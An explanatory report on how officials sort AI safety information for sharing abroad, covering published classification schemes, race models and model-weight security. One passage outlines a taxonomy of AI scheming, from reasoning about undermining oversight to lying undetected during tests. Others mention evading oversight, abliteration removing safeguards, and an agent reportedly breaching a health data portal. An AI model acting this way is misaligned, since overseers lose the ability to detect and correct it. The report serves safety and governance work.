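# Classifying sensitive information in cross-border AI safety research

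## What is shared across borders in AI safety research, and how sharing can do harm

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm, through accident or misuse, and how to prevent it. Much of it crosses borders. University researchers write papers with foreign colleagues, government institutes test the same systems together, and scientists and diplomats meet to discuss the risks. Some of the technical information they share could help a rival build stronger systems, reveal what a country can do, or expose a weakness to attack. Classifying this information means deciding, for each item, which of these dangers it carries, who may have it, and in what form.

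A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are among the most sensitive items shared, because anyone who holds them can run and modify the model. Researchers also share the methods and results of evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. The methods often include elicitation, which uses prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers also exchange knowledge of safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing a deployed model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or filtering what users type in. Much of the rest consists of incident reports, risk forecasts, standards and research agendas.

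Items with the same label, such as "evaluation result", can differ in how sensitive they are. The level of detail matters, since the general conclusion that a model can help with hacking reveals less than files that let someone else repeat the test. An item's age also matters, relative to how quickly others reach the same point on their own. So does the recipient, which could be a close ally, a multi-country network, a rival government or the public. Items that are harmless individually can reveal something sensitive when combined (the aggregation effect). Published schemes reduce these factors to a few sharing tiers, ranging from "share by default" through "decide case by case" to "do not share by default".

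### The channels

Co-authored papers are the oldest channel. Researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American safety papers, and it has kept that place, though the complete data stop at 2022. Most American safety research has no foreign co-author. Companies also carry knowledge abroad. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning.

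AI safety institutes are a newer route for sharing research across borders. These are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks; some now have other names. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024, before its release. A wider International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run a pilot test using software from two of its members, Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) reports that participants at the network's first meeting promised to share research findings, results of domestic evaluations, approaches to interpreting tests, and technical tools, all "as appropriate". This wording leaves each member to make the hard decisions about what to share. This burden is greatest for Britain and the United States, because the leading developers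 are in their jurisdictions and the other members have less to share.

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks on state policy between private citizens of different countries. They let scientists suggest ideas that officials cannot yet propose. At one dialogue, Western and Chinese academics recommended joint research on ways to verify claims about AI systems.

Talks between governments have moved more slowly. In Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended the first US-China meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, say the American delegation came to discuss runaway AI but the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls. Six months later the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the effort then lapsed. It revived in 2026 amid alarm over Mythos, a model from the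 American developer Anthropic with exceptional skill at breaking into computer systems. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". By November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release, alongside a direct channel for serious incidents. Information about testing practices needs to be sorted by sensitivity before anyone shares it.

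### Why countries share

Thurnherr gives three reasons for an institute to share. First, partners who see early results, methods and research plans can build on the work instead of repeating it, which matters when every institute is short of staff. She cautions, however, that some duplication is healthy in a young science, since a method that only one team has tried may be wrong. Second, agreement on risks and standards spares developers conflicting national requirements and gives them less reason to move to the country with the weakest requirements. Third, openness builds trust that a country may need later in a crisis.

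Countries also have reason to share safety methods to protect themselves, because an accident involving one country's AI can harm another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a 2026 case in which Australia said that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had breached a government health data portal. A country in Australia's position benefits if the developer's home country has good safety methods, whether or not the two countries are friendly.

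In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides clearly gained from fewer accidents, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons themselves. Much of the difficulty with AI is in sharing a safety technique without revealing the system it protects, since the two are often hard to separate.

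The case for sharing rests so far on reasoning and precedent, and nobody has quantified the benefits. Bucknall and colleagues explicitly leave the specific benefits of each research area to later work. The case against also rests mostly on plausible ways that sharing could do harm, with few documented losses.

### How sharing can do harm

Three works describe those mechanisms, each for a different kind of exchange. Guest and Williams (2024) wrote about unofficial US-China dialogues in *Topics for track IIs*, Bucknall and colleagues about joint technical research between rivals, and Thurnherr about the British and American institutes' dealings with their network.

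Guest and Williams begin with proliferation, the spread of information that helps others build AI systems with offensive or dual-use capabilities ("dual-use" means serving both civilian and military ends, or both beneficial and harmful ones). Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model easier to steer and therefore safer, but also more useful for whatever purpose its owner has. Because of this side effect, called a capability externality, a country that shares a safety method in good faith can strengthen a rival's weapons programme. More capable rivals may also mean more accidents, because a narrower lead tempts developers to skimp on precautions and having more builders makes it more likely that one of them is careless.

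Bucknall and colleagues divide this worry into two risks. Joint work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, as human-feedback training did, or it may help one rival catch up. Sharing elicitation techniques could do the latter. For example, testers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" markedly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since written the instruction into some products. A tester who shares an unpublished technique of this kind lets the recipient improve its models with almost no effort. Choosing the recipient carefully addresses the risk of a rival catching up. But excluding a foreign partner does little to prevent progress everywhere once the home team publishes, so the decision there is whether to do the research at all.

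Capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's or developer's wishes, how capable its AI systems are. It can happen without any transfer of know-how. If a participant in a dialogue mentions that a company has started red teaming (attacking its own model to find flaws) for one particular dangerous capability, the others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the company's model is close to having it. According to Guest and Williams, a rival that learns about another side's capabilities can invest in countering a strength or attack a weakness, and it may act more boldly once it no longer has to guess.

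Some officials regard this as a reason to hold talks. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, argued for dialogue, calling it "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its failures and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Anyone preparing for such a meeting should assume that an official in Beijing has made the same argument about the United States.

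Cooperation can also expose national secrets unrelated to a country's AI capabilities. To estimate how much damage AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a power grid or a telephone network, researchers need detailed knowledge of that system, which a joint study would give to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues also warn about the access that joint work gives a partner. If two countries together developed a mechanism for checking how much computing power each uses to train models, one of them could hide a backdoor in it and later feign compliance. Developing the mechanism in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make that harder.

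Thurnherr adds that sharing can make developers lose trust in an institute, a harm the other two works barely discuss. An institute that cannot compel companies to cooperate depends on their goodwill for access to unreleased models. If it shares a model's test results with a dozen foreign partners before the model goes on sale, and a competitor obtains those results, the company has strong reason to hand over less next time. The institute then has less information for its own work and less to share with anyone else.

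| Way of doing harm | Guest and Williams | Bucknall and colleagues | Thurnherr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing capabilities everywhere | In part, through capability externalities | Separate entry | No separate entry |
| Advancing a rival's capabilities | Core of "proliferation" | Separate entry | Under leaks |
| Revealing how capable a country's AI is | Separate entry | No separate entry | In part, through leaked test results |
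| Exposing other national secrets | In part, such as weak AI in critical infrastructure | Separate entry | In part, such as reports of break-ins at developers |
| Giving a partner the chance to do harm | Outside their scope | Separate entry | No separate entry |
| Losing developers' trust | A footnote on developers' own worries | No entry | Separate entry |

According to all three works, safety research can leak capability to a rival. Most of the gaps come from the different settings the works cover. For example, people talking in a conference room do not give each other access to a test system, so Guest and Williams had little cause to discuss backdoors. An exchange that mixes settings, such as a joint test followed by a workshop, needs to be checked against all six rows.

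### Does disclosure make a race more dangerous?

Information about capabilities is unusual because governments sometimes want their rivals to have it. Arms control can reduce tensions by easing the fear of a surprise attack, and agreements are easier to reach when each side can show the other what it has. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries disclosed a good deal on terms they had chosen. They let others fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory and agreed in advance on the resolution of the sensors.

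Formal models differ on whether disclosure also affects the pace and care of AI development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

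If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up and is *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the chance of disaster in the model is zero when nobody knows anything, 33 per cent when teams know only their own skill, and 42 per cent when all skills are public. The paper therefore warns that information adds to the danger.

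The ranking can change with the model's settings, however. With half the enmity and µ at 0.5, so that cutting corners counts for more than skill, the same formulas give a risk of 78 per cent with private knowledge and 67 per cent with public knowledge. Total ignorance is still safest, at 50 per cent, but no real developer is that ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and in their model lower enmity always reduces the risk.

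*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the older model's assumption that the team with the best score is certain to win. In its two-state model, the better performer is only more likely to win. If the states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state's chance of winning is exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. Luck plays a large part when *m* is low, and the results converge on those of the older model as *m* grows without limit.

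Revealing capabilities then reduces competition between states that learn they are far apart, but leads states that learn they are close to cut safety to get ahead. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high; in the paper's plotted example, the order reverses at *m* = 6. So the two models differ mainly in how much a small lead is worth, and nobody has a good way to measure that for AI.

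Cold War history offers a case for each effect. In the late 1950s, Soviet boasts encouraged the US Air Force's belief that the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own at speed. By 1961 Washington had learned that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and they hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects are possible but not which is more common.

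Applying these models to a particular exchange takes some care, because both treat a state or a developer as a single calculating actor and compare a world where all sides know the facts with one where they do not. A careless remark at a workshop gives one side only a fragment of the facts, which may mislead. Guest and Williams doubt that leaks would reliably correct exaggerated fears, because new information also raises estimates that were too low. They suspect that states more often overestimate their rivals, since security agencies tend to assume the worst, but note that ChatGPT surprised many governments. In other models, sharing itself encourages restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to hold back in one technology by sharing discoveries in another.

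Guest and Williams conclude that national security is a much stronger reason than racing to worry about unintended disclosure, and the state of the models of racing supports this conclusion. An official who wants to withhold a capability estimate because it would speed up the race should be able to say how close the two sides are and how much a small lead would help. Without both answers, the racing argument could just as easily favour release.

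## Published schemes for sorting the information, and a procedure built from them

Four works from 2024 and 2025 offer ways to sort the information that AI safety researchers might share across borders. Two assume the recipient is a friendly government institute and two assume it is a rival, which explains many of the differences between them. None gives officials a complete procedure for reviewing material and reaching a decision, but together they supply most of the steps.

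### Sorting for friendly institutes

Thurnherr begins with an item that would do some good if the British or American institute shared it with the international network. She then asks whether the item could advance capability research or add to national security risks if it leaked, and whether it contains sensitive proprietary information, such as a developer's trade secrets. Each answer can be yes, no or unclear.

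If both answers are no, the institute should share the item by default. If either answer is yes, it should withhold the item from the network for now, although it might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case, according to its own country's priorities. Thurnherr sorts 14 kinds of information this way.

| Sharing tier | Thurnherr's name for it | Items |
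|---|---|---|
| Share by default | "No Brainers" | Lessons about running an institute, including research agendas; evaluation standards; risk management standards; software for running evaluations; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | "Gray Area" | Preliminary safety and evaluation research; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out; results of post-release tests; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods |
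| Do not share by default | "High Trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at developers; results of pre-release tests, before the model is out; access to unreleased models; proprietary model information, such as weights, datasets and algorithmic secrets |

The items to share by default mostly concern how to do the work. For example, a definition of an incident specifies how much damage counts and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it. Agreeing on a definition would make an international reporting system easier to set up. Risk management standards cover how to estimate a risk, but Thurnherr leaves the political choice of how much risk to accept to each country.

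The case-by-case items could help both partners and attackers. A detailed evaluation method could let more institutes test for a dangerous capability, but a criminal could use the same method to draw out that capability. A forecast that future models will be good at some form of misuse helps governments prepare, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal those models. One of the items to withhold, a detailed report of a break-in at a developer, could show other attackers where the developer's defences are weak. Thurnherr thinks a less detailed version might be safe to share.

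Timing alone can change an item's tier. A pre-release test result belongs in the "withhold" tier until the developer releases the model, and in the "decide case by case" tier afterwards. The result is the same after release, but a competitor can do less with it and the developer has less reason to object to sharing it.

The scheme is weaker on benefits. An item must have some benefit to enter the scheme, but after that a single yes rules out sharing it, however large the benefit. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model could disable a type of power grid used in several member countries. Few findings would matter more to those countries, yet under the two questions the result would not be shared with the network.

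In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that the institute pass on a warning. The paper, written at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, covers what developers should tell governments about dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. Pistillo and Stix found that existing laws and voluntary commitments mostly leave the timing vague or have developers share the information at release, when it is too late to prepare.

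Pistillo and Stix propose a "zoning taxonomy", which breaks a dangerous capability into precursory capabilities, simpler skills without which the dangerous one is impossible. A burglar, for example, must be able to hold tools before he can pick a lock, and to pick a lock before he can empty a vault. Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in order of cause and effect, an idea they take from the event trees of nuclear safety. The skills fall into a series of zones leading to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

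The worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the early zones, a system can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Further along, it can reason about pursuing its goals covertly, and then about the need to undermine oversight. After that, it can lie about its capabilities or goals during a test. In the zone next to the red line, it can do so undetected under strong oversight.

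The zone determines how strictly an institute protects a finding, up to formal classification as a state secret if necessary. Whatever the zone, developers would report each precursory capability to their home institute as soon as a test revealed it, and institutes would alert one another if the receiving institute could guarantee enough security. Pistillo and Stix point out that the British institute has already shared its test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart.

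Thurnherr's position overlaps with that of Pistillo and Stix. She objects to sending such results to the whole network in its current state but allows for sharing with a single ally. Pistillo and Stix require a level of security that some members of the network may not have. They also accept that an institute could pass on only what the recipient needs to act, and such an alert reveals much less than a full set of results. An institute could therefore warn one secure ally today and satisfy both positions.

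They still differ on how developers would react. Thurnherr fears that a company would hold back information if news of its unreleased model went abroad. Pistillo and Stix expect companies to be fairly open with an institute that does not compete with them and, in most countries, does not regulate them. The European Union's AI Office both tests models and enforces rules, so they suggest a firewall between its testers and its enforcers. Evidence of how developers responded to past exchanges would settle the matter, but neither work reports any.

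The zones also rank only what a finding reveals about a model, which leaves out the testing methods. An unpublished elicitation technique may be valuable to a rival even if it brought out only an early-zone skill. Nor do the zones reflect what others already have. If several public models show a precursory capability, an alert about one more model adds little information, but the capability stays in the same zone. The zones for scheming are only an illustration, and developers and governments would have to agree on the steps and the red lines before using the taxonomy.

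### Sorting for rivals

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of joint research instead of single items. The areas are verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they ask whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. They conclude that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations.

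Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system or its resources. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including developers' safety frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. Both areas rank as easier for much the same reason, which is that the parties can usually limit the work to what they both already know. A check confirms or refutes a statement that one side has chosen to make, and a protocol is common knowledge written down in an agreed form.

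Neither area is free of risk. Some methods of mathematical proof can uncover properties of a system that its developers did not know about, and an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see how the operator guards the building. Protocols can be misused for political ends. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese companies have pushed standards that favour them through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and that China can then enforce those standards on foreign companies. They consider such misuse the exception, however, and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

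Infrastructure includes both software tools and the computing clusters on which researchers run experiments. Most of it can be used for almost any purpose, so a cluster built for safety experiments can also train a system meant to do harm. A partner could also tamper with shared equipment. However, so much AI infrastructure already exists that one more tool may add little, and when rivals share a system, each is more likely to notice what the other is doing with it.

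Evaluations are harder mainly because joint work on them can involve sharing elicitation techniques. A numerical test of a dangerous capability also gives anyone who wants that capability a score to aim for. Joint testing may require access to the models and to the systems that test them. But Bucknall and colleagues see much less risk in tests for false or biased content, or in jointly writing a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

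Each rating therefore covers a wide range of cases. Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals need not avoid the two harder areas. An official who turned down a joint test for biased content because "evaluations are high risk" would be misusing their work. An area's rating is a reason to look more closely at a proposal, but it cannot replace a decision about that proposal.

Guest and Williams go down to the level of topics, for unofficial dialogues between Americans and Chinese. Their test is whether people can discuss the topic usefully without non-public technical details or non-public facts about capabilities. Topics that need neither are lower-risk, and Guest and Williams find some under each of seven themes:

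- safety practices at developers, such as risk assessments and outside audits
- national regulation, such as whether one regulator works better than several
- international institutions and red lines
- ways to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of third countries
- the paths by which accidents or misuse could lead to catastrophe
- safety methods with low capability externalities, such as anomaly detection, which notices when a system behaves unusually
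- evaluations, as long as the discussion keeps to how to govern them and to tests of whether a model could evade human oversight

The last theme leaves out tests for offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build biological weapons. A method for such a test often includes ways to strengthen the capability, which a rival could use against the country that shared the method. It is harder to see how a rival would weaponize a model's ability to escape its operators.

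Most of the themes include some riskier topics. Participants can safely compare the two countries' regulators, but if they discuss which risks a regulator should tackle first, they may draw on what they have seen in unreleased models. They can explain the norms researchers follow when deciding what to publish without helping anyone get round them, but explaining how a company secures its model weights might help someone steal the weights.

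A delegation can also reveal information through what it emphasizes, for instance if it keeps returning to AI-designed biological weapons. Sorting the remarks one by one will not catch this, because no single remark needs to be sensitive. Someone has to read the whole agenda and ask what the choice of subjects implies.

### The same six items under each scheme

The table applies the four schemes to six items. Where a scheme gives no rating for an item, the entry is in italics and is inferred from the scheme's reasoning.

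| Item | Thurnherr | Pistillo and Stix | Bucknall and colleagues | Guest and Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of an AI incident | Share by default | Not covered | In an easier area | *Lower risk* |
| Software for running tests, without the test tasks | Share by default | Not covered | In a harder area, but a safer part of it | *Lower risk if already public* |
| An unpublished technique for anomaly detection | Decide case by case | Not covered | Not rated | Lower risk, unless it depends on details of a particular system |
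| A detailed method for testing hacking ability | Decide case by case | Not covered | In a harder area, and sensitive | Higher risk |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Do not share by default | Alert secure institutes, with more protection nearer the red line | *In a harder area* | Higher risk |
| A detailed report of a break-in at a developer | Do not share by default | Not covered | Report not rated; reporting standards are in an easier area | *Higher risk* |

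The method for testing hacking ability shows the effect of the recipient most clearly. Thurnherr considers sharing it with friendly institutes, which has the obvious benefit that more of them could run the test, and she worries that it might leak. Guest and Williams consider sharing it with the rival, which would be harmful even without a leak.

Thurnherr is more cautious about anomaly detection than Guest and Williams, even though she writes about sharing with friendly partners. This is because she sorts research by its stage and puts all unpublished results in the case-by-case tier, since some of them might advance capabilities. Guest and Williams sort by technique and judge that anomaly detection does little for a model's performance. Thurnherr says that future work should divide her categories more finely, and a category for safety methods that do little to advance capabilities might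 well belong among the items to share by default.

The disagreement about test software is mostly about labels. Bucknall and colleagues rate infrastructure as a harder area, but their category includes computing clusters as well as software. They say frameworks such as Britain's *Inspect* probably reveal nothing sensitive about national infrastructure, and that working together on the software would probably not carry the risks of sharing evaluation methods.

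All four schemes rest on expert judgement. None includes a check of its tiers or ratings against a record of which past exchanges did damage. Thurnherr calls her framework provisional and expects it to need frequent changes. Bucknall and colleagues rate each area in words and do not estimate how likely each harm is.

Agreement between the schemes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from a small group of connected researchers. Thurnherr co-wrote the study by Bucknall and colleagues, which has 22 authors. Saad Siddiqui, its joint lead author, advised Guest and Williams, and Thurnherr thanks Guest for his comments on her paper. No author on any of the four works lists a Chinese affiliation. Chinese officials may consider different information harmless, so a British or American official preparing an exchange with them would do well to ask.

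### A procedure in eight steps

Each scheme starts with an item that already has a label and ends with a tier, a rating or a level of protection. A real package, such as the report of a joint test with its data and annexes, needs work before and after those steps. The following procedure puts the parts of the four schemes in order. It also draws on *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI and whom to tell about the results. The procedure is not a published standard and has no record of use.

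1. Split the package into items. A test report may contain a headline score, the test tasks, the prompts that got the best performance out of the model, and a description of the developer's system. These can belong in different tiers. If nobody separates them, the most sensitive paragraph decides what happens to the whole report, or else it slips through with the rest. Thurnherr expects finer categories to leave fewer answers at "unclear".

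2. Name each item's kind. It may be a standard, a test result, a test method, a safeguard, an incident report, or access to a model. Go by the contents and ignore the title, because a word such as "infrastructure" can mean a public software package or a room full of chips. An item that seems to be of two kinds probably needs splitting again.

3. Name the harm, and the benefit with it. Say who could do what with the item that they could not do before. "This is sensitive" does not answer the question, but "a competitor could copy this prompt and improve its own model" does. Consider also what the recipient could infer from the fact that the item exists. Then describe the benefit just as concretely, by saying which partner would use the item and for what. Thurnherr asks only whether there is a benefit, so this is the place to consider how large it is. If nobody can name a plausible harm, there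 is no case for withholding the item.

4. Set a starting tier. Use Thurnherr's two questions, as though the item were going to a network of friendly institutes. If an answer is "unclear", write down which fact would settle it and who could supply that fact, which will often be the developer. If the item is a finding about a dangerous capability, also note how close the capability is to a red line. A finding near the line needs stronger protection, and it also gives a stronger reason to warn someone.

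5. Adjust for detail and age. A general account of a break-in may be safe to share when the full report is not, and a test result becomes less sensitive after the model's release. Check what is already public, too. Guest and Williams point out that a discussion based only on published research adds little risk. The adjustment can go the other way if an item turns out to be more specific than its kind suggests, as when a standard for testing includes the prompts that testers used.

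6. Check the recipient and the law. If the recipient is one close ally, an item that starts as "do not share by default" may become a case-by-case decision. For a network, judge by the member with the weakest security, since every member will have a copy. If the recipient is a rival, ask whether the item contains non-public technical details or reveals non-public capabilities, and withhold it by default if it does. Assume that rivals will read anything made public.

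Legal checks also apply and can stop an exchange at any tier. Bucknall and colleagues describe the usual checks for academics, who may have to look up partners on sanctions lists, ask about those partners' military links, and consult export control lists. They add that few of these checks take account of the details of a particular technology. An exchange that passes them is allowed but may still be unwise.

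7. Choose the form of sharing. The choice is rarely between the full file and nothing. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured sharing the broad insights of a risk model widely and keeping detailed scenarios and numerical values for trusted technical bodies. Some of them thought that the structure of such a model, meaning which causes lead to which harms, was often more useful to others than the numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. In the same way, an institute can share the conclusion of a test without the tasks, or send an alert without the evidence behind it. Before anything leaves, read the chosen items together, because of the aggregation effect.

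8. Set a review date, and list the events that should bring it forward. The workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but participants generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update, and that a fixed calendar was not enough. Their examples included the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, and the failure of a central assumption. The same events can change an item's tier. A change in the law can do so as well: if an institute gains the power to compel developers to hand over information, it depends less on their goodwill, which is one of Thurnherr's main reasons for caution. It helps to record the reasons for each decision, so that a reviewer can see which of them still hold. Reviews matter most for what an institute has withheld. It can release an item later but cannot take one back, and without a date in the diary a temporary refusal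 tends to become permanent.

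## Model weights and the information needed to rebuild a model

The weights of an unreleased model are the clearest case for withholding information. Thurnherr lists them with datasets, algorithmic secrets and development know-how as items to withhold by default, but what these items could save a rival varies widely, from a few weeks of work to the full cost of developing a model.

### Why weights are the clearest case

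Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The weights may also reveal the architecture, since their structure reflects it.

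Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. The developer of a closed model runs it on machines it controls, so it can filter requests and watch for misuse. Anthropic, for instance, banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can't ban someone who runs a model on their own computer. That person can also alter the model, for example by "abliteration", which removes its safety constraints.

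A leaked copy is also permanent. RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024. A developer can repair a failed safeguard on its own service for every user at once, but it cannot repair a copy on someone else's disk.

The size of model weights gives them some protection against theft, though not much. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in 8 bits, or one byte, takes up 1.05 terabytes, which is 8.4 trillion bits. A link that carries 1 gigabit, or a billion bits, per second can send the file in 8,400 seconds, about 2.3 hours. Storing each parameter in 16 bits doubles the time, while a link ten times faster would send the 8-bit version in 14 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing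 traffic to 10 megabits per second, the theft would take almost ten days, which leaves much more time to notice it. An approved transfer to a partner gives up this advantage, because a thief can then target the partner's complete copy instead.

A partner with a model's weights can retrain the model to find out what a determined criminal could get from it, or study its internal workings. An ordinary chat service allows neither. But RAND notes that most uses of weights do not require the freedom to read all of them, so developers can offer interfaces that resist copying. A partner who asks for weights should therefore be able to name the experiment that needs the full weights. Otherwise, the partner probably needs only access to the model. Export rules may also restrict a transfer that seems sensible on technical grounds.

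### RAND's security levels

People who discuss weight security often use the levels RAND set out in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
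|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but better access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
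| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND expects a system at SL4 to "likely thwart" most attacks in the corresponding category, but requires only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attacks in its own. RAND also estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 operations in the SL4 category a year. A partner at SL3 is therefore exposed to routine espionage as well as rare all-out attacks.

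The recipient's security level is the one that matters when deciding whether to share weights. If a developer at SL4 sends weights to an institute at SL2, a professional criminal with a few million dollars may now be able to steal them. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a thief from another country. RAND expects organisations to have a much harder time when their own country's intelligence services use state power against them. This matters for transfers abroad because even a partner's excellent engineers may be unable to refuse their own government.

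The levels are limited as evidence because they summarise expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones. A sender also learns little from a level unless someone has checked that the recipient meets it. Under RAND's benchmark for SL2, weights are not stored on laptops, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI researchers sometimes still store them there.

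Two later works build on RAND's 2024 report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the highest of the report's five levels into requirements for data centres. The other, also by RAND, extends the levels from weights to know-how, which is harder to protect.

### Grading what a rival would need to rebuild the model

A rival without the weights has to train its own model, which takes computing power, data and expertise. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), the RAND follow-up, compares the theft of weights with the theft of methods. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method doesn't run on its own but can be applied to one model after another. The report concludes that certain methods are in some respects more valuable than any single model. Weights are the clearest case for withholding because the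 harm from their theft is immediate and requires little of the thief, even if a method might help a rival more over ten years.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing power a method saves. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If a set of methods puts its owner *t* months ahead of a rival, a rival that obtains those methods needs only 1/2^(*t*/8) of the computing power it would otherwise use. A 12-month lead cuts the cost of a $100 million training run to about $35 million, and a 24-month lead cuts it to $12.5 million. The estimate assumes that progress continues at its 2012–2023 average rate and that the rival can use the methods at once, so it is more reliable for comparing items than for estimating their dollar value.

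The final training run is also only part of the cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The difference suggests why training records are sensitive, although it doesn't measure the cost of V3's experiments, because the hardware serves many projects. A rival that obtains a log of what a developer tried and abandoned can avoid paying for the same experiments.

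The table ranks the items by how much each would probably save a capable rival. Neither RAND report estimates these savings, so the order is a judgement based on what each item contains.

| Item | What it saves | What the rival still needs | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an unreleased model | Nearly the whole cost | Computing power to run the model | Withhold |
| Complete training code, with settings | Years of engineering and many failed attempts | Data, computing power and skilled staff | Withhold |
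| Unpublished algorithmic methods | From almost nothing to years of progress, repeated with each new model | Code, data, computing power and skilled staff | Withhold if the gain is large; otherwise case by case |
| Training records | Experiments that would have failed | A project similar enough for the lessons to apply | Withhold detailed logs; general lessons case by case |
| Data recipes: how to choose, clean and mix training data | Trial and error over data | The data and the rest of the system | Case by case |
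| Architecture facts, such as the number and type of layers | A little design work, unless the design is new | Almost everything else | Case by case; share if already public |

A single item can differ greatly from what its row in the table suggests. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was enormously valuable, yet a researcher could have explained its main idea in one conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. A training system of tens of thousands of lines of code is at least awkward to steal, whereas a new way of prompting a model may fit into a few sentences.

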